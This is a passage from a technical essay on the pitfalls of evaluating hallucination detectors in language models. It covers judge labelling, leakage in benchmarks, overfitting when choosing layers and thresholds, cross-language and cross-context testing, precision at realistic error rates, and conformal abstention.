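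Wrong answers tended to be longer, and this was not only an artifact of bad labels. With judge labels and five worked examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. A detector that needs hidden states or ten extra samples should at least beat a word count, so studies should report results for both.

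Another problem with the judge labels is that Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B refused 924 of 4,150 questions, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers labelled wrong. A detector could score well on that test partly by recognizing refusals such as "I don't have enough information", which readers can recognize without a detector.

### Which label errors matter

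Some label errors do little harm. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish errors that are unrelated to a detector's score from errors that share a cause with it. Suppose 90% of the "right" labels and 90% of the "wrong" labels are correct, and the mistakes are random. A detector with a true AUROC of $A$ will then have a measured AUROC of

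$$0.5+(A-0.5)(0.9+0.9-1)$$

Label errors can lower a true 0.80 to 0.74 and a true 0.70 to 0.66. Both move toward 0.5, but the better detector still ranks higher. If the label errors and the detector's score both depend on length, the ranking can change, and more data won't correct it.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods and found that answer length did about as well as the others when labels were based on word overlap, but ranked last when the labels came from a judge model. Janiak and colleagues found length more useful, so its value evidently depends on the models and prompts. Santilli and colleagues also warn against using one model as both judge and detector, since it may make mistakes on the same answers in both roles.

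Judges can bring the length problem back, depending on their instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human labels on 900 answers. Under one prompt, the judge had to reject anything the reference didn't support, and under another, only contradictions and false claims. Of the 147 Mistral 7B answers that the human had accepted, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 under the stricter prompt and 40 under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar labels under both prompts.

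With the stricter prompt, the judge can reject a correct answer because it adds a true detail to a short reference, as the Jane Austen answer does. When Valjakka and colleagues removed such additions, the share of correct answers that the judge rejected fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. So even with a capable judge, someone has to compare a sample of its labels with human ones, including labels for answers that it accepted.

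### Clues in the test material

Some tests use right and wrong answers written in advance, and the wording alone may reveal which are which. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined six collections, four of which use prepared answers. They report that the prompt in one of these four, HaluEval, contains both a right and a wrong answer. A score that only compared the words of answers with the reference had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval.

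That score uses the reference, which a real detector doesn't have, so it doesn't prove that probes rely on the same clue. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test of their own probe, DRIFT, is more convincing. DRIFT reads the differences between hidden states at several layers, and it scored 0.96 on the prepared answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The score may have dropped only because a model's own errors are harder to detect than someone else's, but those are the errors users will encounter.

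*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports probe AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval questions. Given the result for DRIFT, a near-perfect score on HaluEval is weak evidence that a probe can detect confabulations.

### Choosing the layer, token and threshold

Building a probe involves choosing a layer, a token and a classifier, and picking the best combination by its test score makes the probe look better than it is. Suppose a model has 32 layers that contain no information about correctness, and the test has 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Each layer's probe will have an AUROC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04. If the 32 results were independent, the highest would average about 0.58. The real inflation is smaller because neighboring layers give similar results, but researchers often try several tokens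 and classifiers as well, which increases it.

The remedy is to divide the questions into three sets: one for fitting the probe, one for choosing the layer, token and threshold, and one used only once, for the reported result. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) does this, with 5,000 test examples that play no part in choosing a model.

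Published results don't always make clear whether researchers used separate data to choose which layer or tokens to report. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports two of its comparison methods at an "oracle layer", *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* reports the block with the highest AUROC averaged over three seeds, and Tianyi Zhou, Medina and Chawla report the best result from several sets of tokens. Unless the choice used separate data, these figures are upper limits.

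Researchers can't rely on a layer number copied from another study, because the best layer varies with the model and sometimes with the question set. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, the best layer for Llama 3.1 8B was between 12 and 14, depending on the question set, but for Qwen2.5-7B it was always 18. Wang, Cao and colleagues tried seven rules for choosing a layer in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026). For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC over five question sets ranged from 0.603 to 0.725, depending on the rule.

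Their own rule for choosing a layer needs no labels. It uses the first lasting peak in intrinsic dimension, which is roughly how many independent numbers it takes to describe a layer's hidden states. For Llama, this rule averaged 0.7253, compared with 0.7250 for choosing the layer with the lowest validation loss. Their rule had a small lead on summaries, but ordinary validation data seem to be good enough, at least for questions.

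The choice of which token to read can also depend on information that won't be available when the detector is in use. Wang, Cao and colleagues object that finding the exact answer token may require the reference answer, so they read the end of the first sentence instead. This also works better than reading the last token, because Llama often kept writing until it reached the 30-token limit and sometimes contradicted its first answer.

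Even a single threshold can fit the test data too closely. Valjakka and colleagues chose cut-offs for word-overlap and similarity scores first using all the answers, then using only answers outside the part being scored. Agreement with the human labels was 0 to 0.07 lower with the second, fairer method. These thresholds were for labelling answers, but the same thing happens with detector thresholds.

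### New topics, models and languages

A test set drawn from the same source as the training data measures how well a detector works on similar data. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested how changing the language affects detection. They asked four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, factual questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and trained classifiers on numbers from each model's last layer.

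On questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy fell from 77% in English to 26% in Urdu. The detector held up much better, with an AUROC of 0.80 in English and 0.70 in Urdu, but only when its training data included the language of the test:

| Training data | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language as the test | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| English only | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
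| All five languages | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Trained only on English, the detector performed close to chance in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Datta and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical example in which the hidden state is a single number. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and right ones around 5. In Urdu, wrong answers cluster around 10 and right ones around −10. Right and wrong answers are easy to separate within each language, but a rule learned from English would misclassify nearly every Urdu answer.

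No single threshold would work for both languages in that example, even with training data from both. But real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and some of them probably indicate the language, so a classifier can learn what to look for in each language.

Labelling errors may account for part of the gap between English and the other languages. The researchers marked an answer correct if it contained the reference text. A person who checked answers about capitals agreed with that rule on 90% of the English answers they checked, but on only 80% to 82% in the other languages. Many of the disagreements came from names with more than one spelling.

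A change of topic can harm a detector's performance just as much. Orgad and colleagues had already found that probes trained on one task seldom worked on tasks that need different skills. In *PARALLAX*, a DRIFT probe trained on the HaluBench collection scored 0.804 there and 0.522 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on retrieved passages. A probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307 on HaluBench, far below chance. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.91 for DRIFT on HaluBench, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers.

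A detector also needs to be tested again for each new model, including a new version of the same one. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's hidden states, and the right threshold on output probabilities can shift between models too. Villani and colleagues describe their Calibrated Entropy Score as comparable across models and tasks without a new threshold. An AUROC can't support that claim because it doesn't depend on any threshold. Supporting it would require error rates at the same threshold in several models.

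### Separate results for each kind of context

For a system that retrieves documents, the most important change is often in the prompt. An evaluation should report results separately for no context, correct context and misleading context, because combining them can hide a failure or make a detector appear to work when it doesn't. The table shows two invented detectors that either pass or flag each answer. For such detectors, the AUROC is the average of the share of right answers passed and the share of wrong answers flagged.

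| Detector and context | Right answers passed | Wrong answers flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, none | 540 of 600 | 240 of 300 | 0.85 |
| A, misleading | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 0.50 |
| A, combined | 550 of 610 | 240 of 390 | 0.76 |
| B, correct | 95 of 95 | 0 of 5 | 0.50 |
| B, misleading | 0 of 5 | 95 of 95 | 0.50 |
| B, combined | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 | 0.95 |

Detector A misses every error that a misleading passage caused, yet its combined AUROC of 0.76 looks respectable. Detector B accepts every answer given with a correct passage and flags every answer given with a misleading one, so it can't tell right answers from wrong ones within either condition, but its combined AUROC is 0.95.

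Detector B may respond only to the style of doctored passages, as a probe trained on such passages may. If so, it would also flag correct answers that the model gave despite a false passage.

Reporting a separate AUROC for each condition isn't enough when nearly every answer in a condition is wrong, as often happens with misleading context. With 5 right answers and 95 wrong ones, each right answer determines a fifth of the result. A detector that does no better than chance would score between about 0.24 and 0.76 in 95% of such tests. If all the answers are wrong, the AUROC is undefined.

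The same problem affects some of Datta and colleagues' results. Mistral 7B answered only 5% of the questions about countries correctly in Bengali and Urdu, so each test had about 25 right answers among 500. One classifier's AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.77 in these tests have a standard error of roughly 0.05. With so few right answers, it is more informative to count how many wrong answers pass a threshold chosen beforehand and how many right answers it flags.

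Testing how context affects a detector requires changing the context while keeping the questions the same. Wang, Cao and colleagues used three question sets with supporting passages and two different sets without them. With their layer rule, the average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.70 with passages and 0.77 without, while for Mistral 7B it was 0.87 with passages and 0.82 without. The sets differ in so many other ways that neither gap can be attributed to the passages.

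### How many flags are correct

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and its detector has an AUROC of about 0.77. If the scores of right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions with the same variance, the AUROC determines how far apart the two averages are:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

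Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d$ is the distance in standard deviations, about 1.04. A threshold that flags a quarter of the right answers is 0.67 standard deviations from their average, so it flags $\Phi(1.04-0.67)$, or about 64%, of the wrong ones. The detector then flags 64 wrong answers and 225 right ones, so only 22% of its flags are correct.

Someone who checked all 289 flagged answers would read about four and a half for each error found. Checking at random would mean reading ten answers per error, so the detector helps, though much less than "0.77" might suggest. With the same detector and threshold, 72% of flags would be correct if half of all answers were wrong, and about 2.5% if one in a hundred were. A test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers therefore makes the flags look far more reliable than they would be in a system that is usually right.

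Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other:

| Right answers flagged | Wrong answers caught | Correct flags | Answers left | Right, of those left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 1,000 | 90% |
| 45 | 27 | 38% | 928 | 92% |
| 225 | 64 | 22% | 711 | 95% |
| 450 | 85 | 16% | 465 | 97% |

The last two columns show what happens if the system withholds every flagged answer. Plotting accuracy against the share of questions answered gives a curve that is easier to use than an AUROC, because it shows how many answers must be withheld for each gain in accuracy. Here, raising accuracy from 90% to 95% means withholding 29% of the answers, most of which were right. These curves can only be used to compare detectors tested on the same answers, since a more accurate model's curve starts higher even without a detector.

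Detectors with equal AUROCs can have very different ROC curves. For example, a detector might score 54 of the 100 wrong answers below every right answer but be unable to distinguish the other 46 from right ones. Its AUROC would also be 0.77, yet it could catch 54 errors without flagging any right answers. A method that catches errors that vary but misses errors that repeat could behave somewhat like this, which is another reason to report types of error separately.

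### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal abstention is a method of choosing the threshold so that the rate of wrong answers stays below a limit $\alpha$. In a simple version, it works as follows:

1. Grade the system's answers to $n$ calibration questions.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would still give, $k$.
3. Choose the least strict threshold for which $(k+1)/(n+1)\le\alpha$.

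With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the system may let through at most 49 wrong answers. The probability that it answers the next question wrongly is then at most 5%, averaged over random draws of the calibration set.

The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. With the detector from the previous example, the system would withhold 51 wrong answers and about 138 right ones. Of the 810 answers it gave, 49 (6%) would be wrong. A useless detector could meet the same limit by declining about half of all questions at random, so the guarantee doesn't show that a detector works well.

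It also requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as when they are all random samples from the same source. A change of context breaks this assumption. Suppose the calibration prompts had no context and the error rate was exactly 5%. If one in ten new prompts contains a misleading passage, and 90% of those prompts produce wrong answers that pass, as with detector A, the overall error rate rises to 13.5%.

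Including misleading passages in the calibration set restores the guarantee only on average, and only for prompts with the same mix of passages as that set. If 2% of prompts had misleading passages, the system could answer 90% of those prompts wrongly and still keep its overall error rate under 5%. Calibrating separately for misleading passages would solve this, but it requires recognizing them, and a system that could do that would need the detector much less.

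Other guarantees need the same scrutiny. Villani and colleagues prove a limit on how often their score flags a good answer:

$$\text{false flags}\le\exp\!\left(\frac{-2m(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{(\log V)^2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens, $V$ is the vocabulary size, $\mu_0$ is the average token entropy of good answers and $\mu$ is a setting that determines the threshold. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and $\mu$ set 0.5 above $\mu_0$, the limit is 93% for a 20-token answer and falls to 5% only at about 830 tokens. The true rate may be far lower, but for short answers it has to be measured in tests.

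The proof also assumes that the entropies of the tokens in a good answer are independent draws from one distribution. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. A retrieved passage could change the distribution, and a limit calculated without passages would then no longer apply.

### Questions to ask of a published result

1. Who or what labelled the answers, with which instructions, and how often did people agree?
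2. Do refusals count as errors, and do the errors include ones that the model repeats?
3. What AUROC does answer length get with the same labels?
4. Did the model write the answers itself?
5. Which data did the researchers use to choose the layer, token and threshold?
6. Did they test topics or languages that were missing from the training data?
7. How many right and wrong answers were there with no context, correct context and misleading context, and how many of each did the detector flag?
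8. At the error rate expected in use, what share of flags would be correct?
9. If there is a guarantee, which rate does it limit, and do the calibration prompts resemble the real ones?
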